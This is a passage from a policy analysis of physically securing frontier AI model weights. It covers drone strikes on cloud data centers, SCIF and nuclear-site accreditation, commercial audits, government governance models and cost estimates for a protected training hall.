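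One weakness of the method is that it treats the control room as a physical place, although a hacker may reach the control system from another country. SCIF operators must declare the building systems inside the facility and every outside connection, including remote monitoring, to the building systems that serve it. The Department of Defense requires at least moderate protection for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of mission-critical control systems. A lab could go further by denying equipment makers remote control of pumps and breakers, but engineers would then have to visit more often.

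### Attacks from a distance

A saboteur who attacks from outside the fence does not have to pass any doors or sensors. In April 2013, gunmen fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers, and repairs took almost a month. The IAEA includes off-site attacks in its guidance on vital areas, but the timely detection calculation is little help against them because there is no route on which guards could intercept the attacker.

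Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers showed that a state can disrupt cloud services by attacking the buildings that host them. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 cloud services failed after what Amazon first described as "objects" hit its buildings on 1 March 2026. The next day Amazon confirmed that the objects were drones, in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it.

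The failures disrupted banking, payments and ride sharing, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a long recovery because of the physical damage. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month. The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* quotes Amazon advising customers to keep moving their work to other regions.

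Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that a fire or flood in one does not stop the others, but in the Emirates, customers lost service in two zones at once. Backups that fail independently in an accident may fail together in an attack, because the attacker chooses the targets. The training hall's transformers and generators, described above, back each other up but probably stand outdoors within range of the same drones.

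Moving to another region is also much harder for a frontier lab than for a bank. A backup checkpoint elsewhere would preserve the model, but the lab would need another cluster of similar size to continue training, and few companies have one idle.

### What operators can do and what only states can do

| Threat | What the operator can do | What needs a government |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle fire at outdoor equipment | Build solid walls that block the view, keep spare transformers | Investigate and prosecute |
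| Small drone with explosives | Strengthen roofs, put mesh over cooling equipment, spread equipment out | Jam the drone or shoot it down, or authorise someone else to |
| Long-range drones or missiles | Keep backups far away, arrange replacement computing capacity | Air defence, deterrence, diplomacy |
| Seizure by a host country | Keep few weights there, hold the keys elsewhere | Agreements between governments |

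The operator's options become weaker further down the table. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shoots one down may be committing a federal crime, and private radio jamming is illegal. An operator can thicken a roof against a small explosive charge, but a hall that survived a missile would still stop running if the cooling equipment outside were destroyed. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, calls on policymakers to consider how to protect data centers physically. That seems right for the lower half of the table, where more spending by the operator would achieve little.

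Government protection has limits too. The Emirates own American Patriot and THAAD missile defence systems, but drones still reached two Amazon sites. In a war, a government also has to defend air bases, airports and water plants, and a foreign company's data center may not come first. Brookings expects data centers to attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An adversary could harm the United States this way by striking an overseas site, without attacking American soil.

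The problem will grow as companies build frontier sites abroad. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, well within range of Iranian drones. A lab that builds in such a place should at least assume that it could lose the whole site at short notice, and avoid making any training run depend on it.

Where hostile action is a serious risk, SCIF rules say staff may hold only the compartmented material their current work requires. Applied to an AI lab, this would mean no old checkpoints, no backups of other sites and no models that local customers do not use. If attackers might overrun the site, the emergency plan must also explain how to destroy or remove the material, even without electricity.

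A strike can also make theft easier. Firefighters and repair crews have to enter quickly, the alarms may have no power, and drives may be in a building with a hole in its wall. SCIF staff escort emergency crews only as far as practical. Machines should therefore lose their working keys when the power fails, and the lab should keep the long-term keys to its encrypted drives in another country so that the machines cannot get new working keys without its approval.

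## Who approves a site, and on what evidence

Someone has to decide whether a site's walls, guards, vetting and shielding are good enough together. For a SCIF, a government official decides and can keep their agency's material out. For a nuclear plant, a regulator decides and can stop the plant from running. A commercial data center answers mainly to auditors it hires, and an AI lab can currently approve its own building.

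### How a room becomes a SCIF

ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010) sets out the procedure for accrediting SCIFs. ODNI reissued it in December 2016, and the 2020 technical specification describes much the same steps.

The first step is to get what the military calls concept approval. This certifies that there is a clear operational requirement for the room and that no existing SCIF can meet it, according to a briefing by NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's engineering command. The approval also requires the unit to appoint a site security manager, who looks after security during the project and assembles the paperwork.

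The accrediting official then reviews the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before building starts. Adamo Security warns clients that starting without this approval means building "on risk", because the government does not have to accredit the finished facility, even if it follows the construction rules. ODNI also cautions that manufacturers may be wrong when they advertise containers or prefabricated rooms as fit for accreditation without changes.

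The main evidence is the fixed facility checklist, which runs to about 20 pages. It records the height of the fence, the make of the alarm, the size of the air ducts, and the guards' clearances and response time in minutes. One question covers automated building systems, such as power and climate controls, and how they are protected from tampering. The file also contains operating procedures, an emergency plan, the construction security plan and a TEMPEST specialist's review. A contractor's alarm monitoring station needs a certificate from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company, so government accreditation relies partly on commercial assessors.

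Most of the checklist records what equipment the site has. A fence with an alarm gets a "yes" whether the alarm detects 90% of climbers or 50%. The checklist also covers whether staff test the response procedures and keep records, but an AI lab would need the measured results as well to calculate its chance of interrupting a thief.

The accrediting official, or a deputy, inspects the finished room. The official can also require a search for hidden listening devices, which only government-sponsored teams may carry out in a SCIF. A lab without a government sponsor would have to hire a private firm and assess the firm's competence itself.

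If the official is satisfied, the agency issues a letter of accreditation. The letter identifies the room, gives the date and states that the room meets all the standards, apart from any approved waivers. It also specifies whether the room is for open or closed storage and whether people may discuss secrets in it.

The computers need their own approval, sometimes from a different official. Staff normally install classified networks only after the room has its accreditation, though an interim accreditation can let them move equipment in earlier. A training hall, unlike an office, is built to house computers, so a lab that copied the SCIF procedure would need to plan the two approvals together.

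### Waivers, sharing and withdrawal

If a room cannot meet a requirement exactly, the accrediting official may accept a "mitigation", a different method that protects at least as well, and must document why. For example, an extra alarm might make up for a weaker wall. Some requirements allow no mitigation because they depend on tested equipment, such as a particular grade of combination lock.

A room that falls short of the standard needs a waiver. The accrediting official must request it in writing and explain which part of the agency's mission depends on it. The head of the agency or one named senior official decides. ODNI does not allow the accrediting official to fill that role, so the same person cannot both request and approve a waiver.

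An agency also needs a waiver to exceed the standard. Otherwise it could demand thicker walls and so refuse to use another agency's rooms, which uniform rules are meant to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) reported that every intelligence agency must accept a SCIF that another has accredited. This duty applies only to rooms without waivers. An agency that moves in signs an agreement with the host and normally pays for any changes its work requires.

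Accreditation has no fixed expiry date. The site's security officer inspects the room every year, and the accrediting official reviews it at least every five years. A major modification, a change in the threat, or a change in the sensitivity of the work triggers a new accreditation under the current rules.

An AI hall could meet these conditions often. A new generation of accelerators may bring heavier racks and different cooling, which would probably count as a major modification. Each more capable model is also arguably more sensitive than the last. A lab could spend much of its time re-accrediting unless the approval covered planned upgrades.

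If conditions become unsatisfactory, the official can suspend or revoke the accreditation. The SCIF then closes until someone fixes the problem, and staff move all its compartmented material to another SCIF. They can move the contents of a few safes in an afternoon. For a training cluster, the same rule would mean stopping the run and sending the checkpoints to a second approved site, if there is one, so an official might hesitate to suspend a hall's accreditation over anything but a disaster. It would be better for the official and the lab to agree beforehand which faults stop a run and which ones the lab may fix while extra guards watch the hall.

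### Sponsors, clearances and foreign owners

Accrediting a privately owned room is routine. According to the Security Industry Association, the American private sector has over ten thousand secure areas, though most hold less sensitive material than a SCIF does. But a company cannot simply apply for accreditation.

A company first needs a facility security clearance, which despite its name covers the company and not a particular building. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's structure, business integrity and foreign ties, as Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*. Key managers need personal clearances. A company that works in its own SCIF therefore needs separate approvals for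 the company, the staff, the room and the computers.

The government reviews the company's foreign ties for ownership, control or influence that could conflict with the national interest. The company must declare these ties, including foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, the government may require only a board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters. If a foreign parent controls the company, the government may insist that cleared American citizens vote the parent's shares.

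Frontier labs would have foreign investments to declare. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic. Minority stakes like these do not rule out a clearance, but each new funding round could reopen the question. Ordinary data center audits have no equivalent of this review. That is a gap, because an owner may be able to get the weights by instructing the lab to hand them over, without having to steal them.

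A company that does not own a SCIF can hold a "non-possessing" clearance, which lets its staff use classified material at someone else's site. According to Burkhart and colleagues, the Pentagon announced on 3 September 2026 about 50 mobile SCIFs that such companies could use. A lab's security team could hear classified warnings about its attackers in one of these rooms, but the rooms are too small to house a training cluster.

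Even a lab with all these approvals normally could not get a SCIF accredited for weights it trained with its own money for its own customers. SCIFs are for compartmented intelligence, and under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that it or someone working for it produces. The lab could get an accredited room for a classified contract while its most valuable model sat in the next building under whatever protection it had chosen. To accredit the hall that holds the model, the government would need a contract that gave it some control over the weights, or a new law.

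### The complaint about box-ticking

Spangler and Adler, who both have long careers in government security, argue in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that SCIF accreditation has turned into "pure compliance". Under the rules, officials are supposed to weigh threats, vulnerabilities and the value of what the room holds, and then choose efficient countermeasures. Spangler and Adler write that officials instead look for vulnerabilities and demand a fix for each one, without asking whether an adversary would have the means, motive and opportunity to exploit it. As a result, some rooms get too much protection and others too little.

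Spangler and Adler's second complaint is that agencies distrust each other's rooms even though they are required to accept them. Contractors own many of these rooms, but the sponsoring agency treats them as its own, and other agencies have to ask permission to share them. Spangler and Adler want sharing to be the default.

Adapting security measures to each site conflicts to some extent with getting agencies to accept each other's approvals. If every official adapts the measures, a second agency has good reason to ask what the first one left out. A uniform list makes it easier to accept a room unseen, which is the best reply to the charge of box-ticking. The rules allow officials to approve mitigations that protect equally well, so that measures can fit the site and approvals can still carry over, but this only works if agencies trust each other's judgement of what protects equally well.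 Spangler and Adler do not count how often agencies refuse each other's rooms, so it is hard to tell how badly the system fails.

An AI standard would need to rely more on judgement than the SCIF rules do, at least at first, because nobody has enough experience of defending training halls against states to write a reliable checklist. But someone without a stake in the launch date should do the judging, since a company in a hurry can use "risk management" as a reason to skip security measures.

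### Licensing a nuclear site

An American company that wants to run a nuclear power plant applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence. The application includes a security plan showing how the site will defeat the attackers in the design basis threat, along with plans for guard training, the response to an attack and computer security. Once the commission approves these plans, they bind the operator. The operator can change a plan without permission only if the change does not make the plan less effective.

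A SCIF file mainly shows that a room meets a specification, while a reactor's security plan has to show that its security measures together would stop a defined attack. The commission can then test that claim with mock attacks. The reactor's licence lasts up to 40 years and is renewable, but inspections continue throughout.

The commission can modify, suspend or revoke a licence, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of American security regimes (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). The commission also publishes its enforcement actions but withholds details that would help an attacker. Across the seven regimes studied, regulators seemed to reserve punishment for serious or repeated violations and usually gave companies a chance to correct their faults first.

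The IAEA does not license anything, but since 1995 it has offered advisory missions to governments that request them. A team of experts from other countries compares the host's laws and practice with INFCIRC/225 and the relevant treaty, visits one or more sites and suggests improvements. The report goes to the host government, which can keep it secret. The agency had run about 100 missions by 2023.

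Labs could set up something similar among themselves, with visiting experts from other companies and governments. This would help labs that want to improve and might spread good ideas quickly, but it would do little about a careless lab, which could ignore the advice or never invite anyone. Competitors would also be reluctant to show each other their facilities, so the visitors would probably have to come from outside the industry.

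### Certificates and reports for commercial sites

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate chooses a certification body and decides which parts of the organisation the certificate will cover. It also lists the controls it has selected and explains any it has left out. The auditors first read the documents, then visit to check that staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

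A certification's scope matters more than the fact that a lab holds one, because a lab could certify its software development and leave out the building where it trains models. A customer who wants to know whether the building is covered has to read the scope statement, which may be a single sentence.

A Type 1 SOC 2 report gives the accounting firm's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. SOC 2 has no pass mark. The full report lists the tests and any exceptions, so it can be much more informative than a certificate, but usually only customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can read it.

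A company can also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report, which accountants call the carve-out method. A lab that rents its data center can therefore have a clean SOC 2 report that includes no test of the doors or guards where the weights are stored. The reader is supposed to also obtain the landlord's report and check that the two fit together.

For TIA-942, assessors rate the building's cabling, power, cooling and architecture, including physical security, from 1 to 4, and the lowest of these sets the overall rating. Higher ratings mostly mean that the site keeps running when equipment fails or needs maintenance, so even a top rating is weak evidence that the site can stop a spy. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* argues that certification makes companies more accountable internally and reassures customers and regulators. Both effects are plausible, though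 TIA publishes the standard and has an interest in its use.

Newer schemes also leave much to the operator. In January 2026 the British standards body BSI launched a "Mark of Trust" for data centers. Data Centre Review's *BSI launches ‘Mark of Trust’ scheme for data centres* reports that the scheme is modular, so an operator can certify its availability and protection without certifying everything else.

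### Who pays and who finds out

| Scheme | Who decides | Who pays the assessor | Who sees the findings | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF | An official of the sponsoring agency | The government | The agency and the site's security staff | The room closes, and the company may lose the work |
| US nuclear plant | The regulator | The operator, through compulsory fees | The regulator and operator, with limited publication | Repairs, fines, shutdown or loss of the licence |
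| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body the company chooses | The company | The company, while others see the certificate | Loss of the certificate and perhaps of customers |
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm the company chooses gives an opinion | The company | Customers under a confidentiality agreement | Awkward questions and lost sales |
| TIA-942 | A certifier the company chooses | The company | The company, while others see the rating | A lower rating or none |

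Nuclear operators also pay for their own supervision, so payment alone does not make an assessor weak. The difference is that they cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

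The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor. If anything, the problem is worse for data centers, because security is harder to measure than smoke, and nobody can easily repeat a judgement that a vetting programme is "adequate". An AI scheme could adopt all three changes by having an outside body assign the auditors, paying them from a common fund, and having a second team repeat some of the tests, such as trying to get a memory card out of the hall.

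### Australia's scheme for commercial hosts

Australia certifies commercial data centers that hold sensitive government data, partly because of concerns about who owns them. In 2016, Chinese investors bought almost half of the parent company of Global Switch, whose Sydney data center held Defence Department files. The department decided to move its most sensitive files elsewhere, although the building itself had not changed.

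The government introduced the Hosting Certification Framework in 2021 to deal with this and related risks. It applies to data center operators and cloud companies, and covers matters such as their ownership, staff and supply chains. At the "assured" level, a provider accepts financial penalties or similar terms that protect the government if the provider changes hands. At the higher "strategic" level, the government can also set conditions on who owns and controls the provider.

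The framework is a useful compromise in which the government decides whether a commercial host is acceptable, without owning the building or turning it into an intelligence facility. The government has leverage because it is a large customer. The framework protects government data, so a lab's own weights would benefit only if they were in the same hall as that data.

A lab that rents space could write similar terms into its lease, but it would also need the right to block a sale to an unacceptable buyer or to take over the building. Compensation alone would not be enough because a lab in the middle of a training run has no other site to move to, whereas the Defence Department could move its files over several years.

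### Letting the security chief decide

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues keeps the SCIF procedure but transfers the role of accrediting authority from a government official to the lab's chief security officer or the site security manager. This is the only route a lab can take without waiting for a sponsor or a law, and it at least makes a named person responsible. A security chief also knows the systems and can order repairs the same day.

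The weakness is that the approver isn't independent. A security chief works for a chief executive who may want the cluster running before a rival's, and can lose the job for refusing approval. Giving the decision to the site security manager is worse. In a SCIF project, the accrediting official checks that manager's construction security plan, so under the draft the manager could approve their own plan.

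The SL5 Task Force lists as an unresolved question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Anthropic objected that RAND graded it without seeing its internal systems, but most of the people who can see those systems work for Anthropic, which makes the question hard to answer.

Some changes would make self-accreditation more credible without a government. The site manager should never accredit the site. A board committee, rather than the accreditor, could decide on waivers, following the SCIF rule that separates the two roles, and report each waiver to an outside body. Outside inspectors could have full access and send their findings to both the board and the security chief. Other labs and governments would still not have to accept the result, and a board has commercial interests too. Self-accreditation with these changes could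 be enough for SL3, but a claim that a site can resist the strongest states would have to be assessed by someone who knows what those states can do.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways of governing AI security. The first three are complete compliance regimes, and the fourth relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Model | Who runs it | Main evidence | Main sanction | RAND's view of the security achieved |
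|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Security plans, inspections, government penetration tests | Penalties, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Outside assessors, regular scans, incident reports | Loss of the right to serve federal agencies | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and other parties | Outside audits that a committee reviews | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low |
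| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Whatever the company chooses | None beyond market pressure | Low |

The first model resembles nuclear licensing. A developer whose training runs passed a threshold of computing power would register, assess itself and submit a security plan. Officials would review the plan, inspect the site and keep auditing it, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. RAND expects this model to set the highest standard and burden companies the most.

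The second model gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it applies only to developers that want federal business. The SL5 draft predicts that the most dangerous models will be the ones labs use internally to automate their own research. A lab could earn more from such a model than from any government contract, so it could leave the programme.

Developers would understand the rules of an industry certification scheme and might take them more seriously, but a consortium that set a demanding standard could drive away the members that most need it. Certification could still help companies that want better security but fear that their competitors will spend the money on chips instead.

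The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on interviews and on seven existing regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Those regimes mostly defend against less capable attackers than SL5 does. Government enforcement can also disappear. Under one of the seven, the federal chemical security programme, inspectors worked with each plant on a plan that met set outcomes in a way that suited the site. RAND treats this as a good example of proportionate rules, but Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, and the inspectors lost the power to enforce it.

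The chemical programme's flexible approach suits AI better than a fixed checklist, and it would be practical because there are few frontier developers. It would work best inside the first model, with a permanent legal basis. The fourth model could start at once. RAND suggests giving labs access to intelligence, government penetration testing and personnel vetting, all of which they would also need under a stricter regime.

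### The unfinished government standard

Any of these regimes would need a standard to check sites against. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and NIST published its first draft in the area, SP 800-239, in July 2026. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory wrote it with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The comment period closed on 25 September.

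The draft analyses threats to the computing environment, which it divides into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST assigns to a "correlative initiative". An auditor using only the draft could examine how users log in to the cluster but would have no criteria for assessing the fence, the guards or the technicians.

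Work on the rest appears to be under way. At a NIST workshop in July, Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI, a co-author of the draft, spoke about a framework for an AI data center security standard. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a "RAND SL3 Standard", and the SL5 Task Force presented AI705. A separate discussion covered construction and physical and personnel security. NIST's programme gives only the titles of the talks, so it is unclear whether the CAISI framework is the promised companion effort or whether RAND's standard includes a way of approving sites.

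An SL3 standard could be the most useful of these in the near term, since the leading labs are at or just below SL3 and auditors could start checking them against it. RAND did not intend its original benchmarks as a compliance regime, so a standard would fill a gap.

Even with a published standard, Congress or a government customer would have to give someone the power to approve or refuse a site. NIST does not accredit data centers, and private companies can ignore its guidelines unless a law or contract makes them binding.

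### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

One frontier model has already gone into a government-approved site. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories would share it.

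*The classified frontier*, an April 2026 article from the newsletter Exponential View, reports that an OpenAI representative delivered the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and under armed guard. Venado's classified network has no outside connection, so nobody could send the files over the internet. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado for national security research, including work on how plutonium ages.

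The case shows that existing approvals can cover a frontier model. The government already had a guarded site, cleared staff and a classified network, so it did not need a new kind of accreditation for AI. The laboratory still had to approve running a private company's software on a classified machine, and OpenAI had to approve storing a copy of its model weights in a building it did not run.

It is much weaker evidence that accreditation protects weights. OpenAI was offering o3 to the public from commercial data centers, so a thief would naturally have targeted those copies. The classified site mainly protected the scientists' questions and data. It would protect the weights only if every other copy had similar protection, or if the government had the only copy.

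The other limit is scale. Venado has 2,560 of the combined processors that run the model, about a fortieth of the number of chips in a 100,000-chip training cluster. To train a frontier model at an approved site, a lab would need the government either to build a much larger hall or to find a legal way to accredit one the lab had built.

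## What it costs in money, time and research speed

Few public figures exist for the cost of protecting an AI site against attacks by states, and most are for offices or nuclear plants. As a rough estimate based on these figures, walls, guards and vetting would add a few percent to the cost of a large training hall. A long wait for approval could add a fifth or more, because expensive chips would sit idle.

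### What the published figures are worth

*Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Area Development, puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. It cites no source and doesn't specify whether the range includes radio shielding or furniture. The range also has to cover SCIFs from the size of a shipping container to whole buildings. It can help check whether a quotation is plausible, but it is too imprecise for a budget.

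Physical security usually takes 5 percent or less of a data center's building budget, and can take less than 1 percent when major companies build at scale, according to Dunton. An older rule of thumb allowed 1 to 1.5 percent. These shares describe what operators spend now, which may be a poor guide to the cost of stopping a state attacker. A low share does not always indicate neglect, since a large campus can spread the cost of one fence and one control room over many halls.

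Nuclear plants are a better guide to the cost of armed protection. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, has counted about 9,000 security officers at just over 60 plant sites, or roughly 145 per site. It estimated that the industry spent more than $2 billion extra on security after the September 2001 attacks, or at least $30 million per site. The institute has argued against costly new rules, so it had some reason to choose high figures.

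Guarding is the easiest cost to calculate. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each guard also spends nine weeks a year on leave, off sick or in training, the post needs about 5.1 people. A site with ten posts therefore needs around 50 guards.

Shielding is the hardest cost to estimate because manufacturers usually price it by project. Vetting is somewhat easier to estimate. The US government charges its agencies roughly $6,000 for a Top Secret background investigation, though a private company would have to pay for its own investigators and later monitoring.

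### The estimate Congress asked for

The government's figures for SCIFs would be much better evidence. In July 2025, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed that the Director of National Intelligence estimate the cost of bringing every intelligence agency's SCIFs up to ICD 705. Congress enacted a version in December as section 6308 of a larger law (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). It makes each agency head responsible for an estimate and a plan for the work. They had 180 days, until about 16 June 2026.

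The estimates go to congressional committees, and the section does not require anyone to publish them. They would also be of limited use to AI labs because they cover only expected government spending, excluding any costs that contractors absorb, and mostly concern upgrades to existing rooms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also withdrew the common 2028 timetable for upgrades six weeks before the deadline, so agencies may have based their estimates on different schedules.

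### A 100-megawatt training hall

Suppose a lab builds a hall with 100 megawatts of computing equipment. At 120 kilowatts per rack, it would hold about 830 racks and 60,000 accelerators. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a data center ten times as large at $50 to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. Prices have probably changed since then, but a tenth of that sum is a reasonable starting point, so this estimate uses $5.5 billion, with $4 billion for computing equipment and $1.5 billion for the building, power and cooling.

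If the equipment has a useful life of five years, the cost of leaving it idle is:

Idle cost per month = $4 billion ÷ 60 months ≈ $67 million

Chips do not wear out while they are switched off, but they lose value as better ones appear. The estimate also assumes:

- a secure area of 200,000 square feet, at the trade press price for SCIFs
- $150,000 a year for each guard, including equipment and supervision
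- $10,000 a year to vet and monitor each person with access
- $2 million for one shielded room for keys, or $100,000 to shield each rack

The last three are guesses. The high case includes a guard force of 150, about the size of a nuclear plant's, and escorts for outside engineers. At the failure rate Meta recorded, the hall would have about 22 hardware faults a day. If an outside engineer spent two hours on each and needed two escorts, the lab would need 19 full-time escorts. At $250,000 each, they would cost about $5 million a year.

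| Cost over five years | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Secure construction | $70 million | $200 million |
| Shielding | $2 million | $83 million |
| Guards | $38 million for 50 people | $113 million for 150 people |
| Vetting and escorts | $10 million for 200 people | $50 million for 500 people and 19 escorts |
| **Protection without delay** | **$120 million** | **$446 million** |
| Idle equipment | $67 million for one month | $1.2 billion for 18 months |
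| **Total** | **$187 million** | **$1.65 billion** |

Without any delay, protection adds 2 to 8 percent to the price of the hall. The total depends mostly on the length of the delay. The high case exceeds the low case by $326 million for all the protective measures combined and by more than $1.1 billion for the delay. In the low case, two months of idle chips cost more than five years of protection, and in the high case about seven months do.

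If the chips stay useful for three years, the idle cost rises to $111 million a month. A lab that had to rent 60,000 replacement chips at $3 an hour each would pay about $131 million a month. The electricity it saved would offset only about $4 million of that.

Guarding could become a major cost if the lab needed as much protection as a nuclear weapons site. The US nuclear weapons agency spends roughly $1 billion a year on security at eight main sites, or about $125 million per site. At that rate, five years of security would cost $625 million, more than a nine-month delay would. But some of those sites cover many square miles, so a single hall should need far less.

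### Why prices per square foot mislead

The hall in this example costs $7,500 per square foot before any special security, mostly for power and cooling. That is more than seven times the highest SCIF price, so the table adds the SCIF price to this cost. This probably overstates the extra cost of security, since the price of an office SCIF may also include lighting, flooring and other work that any building needs.

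Larger rooms also need less wall for each square foot of floor. A square room of 1,000 square feet has about 126 feet of wall, or one foot for every eight square feet of floor. A square hall of 200,000 square feet has one foot of wall for every 112 square feet. Even if the hall's walls are twice as high, it needs about a seventh as much wall area per square foot of floor as the smaller room.

Pipes and cables, however, raise the cost. An office SCIF needs a few ducts and a modest power supply, while the data hall has to bring in 100 megawatts and remove the same amount of heat. If the lab shields the hall, it has to treat every opening where a pipe or cable passes through. A contractor would do better to price the walls, doors and openings separately than to estimate from floor area.

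If only 50,000 square feet of machine rooms needed secure construction, the Red Zone's cost in the table would fall to between $18 million and $50 million.

### How much of the approval can overlap with building

Area Development and the lawyers Stolley and colleagues both say accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. Neither cites a source, so they may be repeating the same industry estimate. Area Development expected new rules to double this to 24 to 36 months. That forecast looks weaker now that the drafts have run late.

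Neither of them explains when the period starts, which makes a large difference to an AI lab. If it starts with the first application, most of it can overlap with design and construction. The lab could get its plans approved while it waits for permits and a grid connection, and inspectors could visit before builders close the walls. Only the final inspection, the alarm tests and the approval of the computers have to wait until the room is finished.

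A lab that planned accreditation well might wait one to three months after completing its training hall, at a cost of $67 million to $200 million. The wait might be shorter if inspectors approved the empty hall before the chips arrived. But chip orders have long lead times, and a lab that postponed delivery to allow for the inspection could lose its place in the queue. These are guesses, because no lab has taken its own training hall through the SCIF process.

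Approving a large hall in stages would also help. If builders finished its four quarters two months apart and the official inspected them all at the end, the first three would wait six, four and two months. The average wait across the hall would be three months, or $200 million in idle equipment. Separate approvals would avoid this cost, but each finished quarter would need its own walls, entrance and protection from the builders next door.

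Congress seems to think the government's process could be more efficient. Section 6309 of the same law required a plan for tracking accreditations across the intelligence agencies, including how applicants could follow their progress and how agencies could avoid duplicating each other's work.

Labs could avoid most of the wait by approving their own sites, as the SL5 draft allows. But a security chief deciding whether to approve a site would be under pressure not to delay, because one more month of repairs would cost the company $67 million of computing.

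### Building it in or adding it later

Stolley and colleagues warn that retrofitting a SCIF sometimes costs more than rebuilding it, and that contractors cannot do the work while people are using the room. According to Area Development, builders may have to demolish some rooms down to the shell before installing radio shielding. Both were writing about upgrades that agencies expected in 2025, and both firms' readers include companies that might pay for advice on those upgrades, but the reasoning applies to any wall with equipment against it.

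A working AI hall would be harder to convert than an office. Closing the example hall for six months would cost $400 million in idle equipment, twice the highest estimate for the secure construction. A defense contractor can sometimes rent a temporary SCIF during the work, but a lab is unlikely to find 100 megawatts of spare computing at short notice.

IAPS, which interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, also found that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Dunton makes the same point about ordinary data centers, where security measures cut from the budget tend to be retrofitted later.

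A lab that isn't sure it will ever need SL5 could prepare the building without finishing the work. It could leave room for a second wall, bring utilities in at a few planned points and have vetted workers close the walls. Suppose this costs $40 million and would shorten a later closure from six months to two. Saving four months is worth $267 million, so the preparation is worth paying for if the lab thinks its chance of needing the upgrade is above 15 percent. Most labs should probably put the chance higher than that, given how quickly they expect their models to become more dangerous.

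### What researchers lose

Accreditation would also slow research. Leaving phones in a locker and passing through a controlled entrance might take 15 minutes a day, or about 3 percent of an eight-hour day. An isolated network could slow work much more, because researchers would have to request outside software and data that they now download themselves. Anthropic has not published a figure for this slowdown based on its prototypes.

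If the restrictions made a research team 10 percent less productive, the team would fall about five weeks behind over a year. For 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year in pay and shares, the lost time would be worth $100 million a year. Over five years, the loss would exceed the cost of all the protective measures in the high case. The 10 percent is only an assumption, but the estimate suggests that a lab should spend generously on anything that makes secure work more convenient, such as a fast screening service for outside software.

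Escorts could also slow training if the run had to stop for each repair. With 22 faults a day, waiting ten minutes for an escort each time would waste about 15 percent of the cluster's time, or $10 million a month. Spare machines mostly prevent this, since the run can restart without the broken machine and the repair can wait.

Hiring would slow down too. A lab that recruits 200 researchers a year would lose about 33 years of work annually if each waited two months for vetting, and about 133 years if each waited eight months, the recent time for a Top Secret clearance. New staff could work on unprotected projects while they wait, but some candidates would take another job.

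These losses may shrink as AI models do more of the research, because phone bans and clearance delays do not affect models. Isolation would still slow down a model's work when it required new data or software from outside.

### The delay Anthropic accepted

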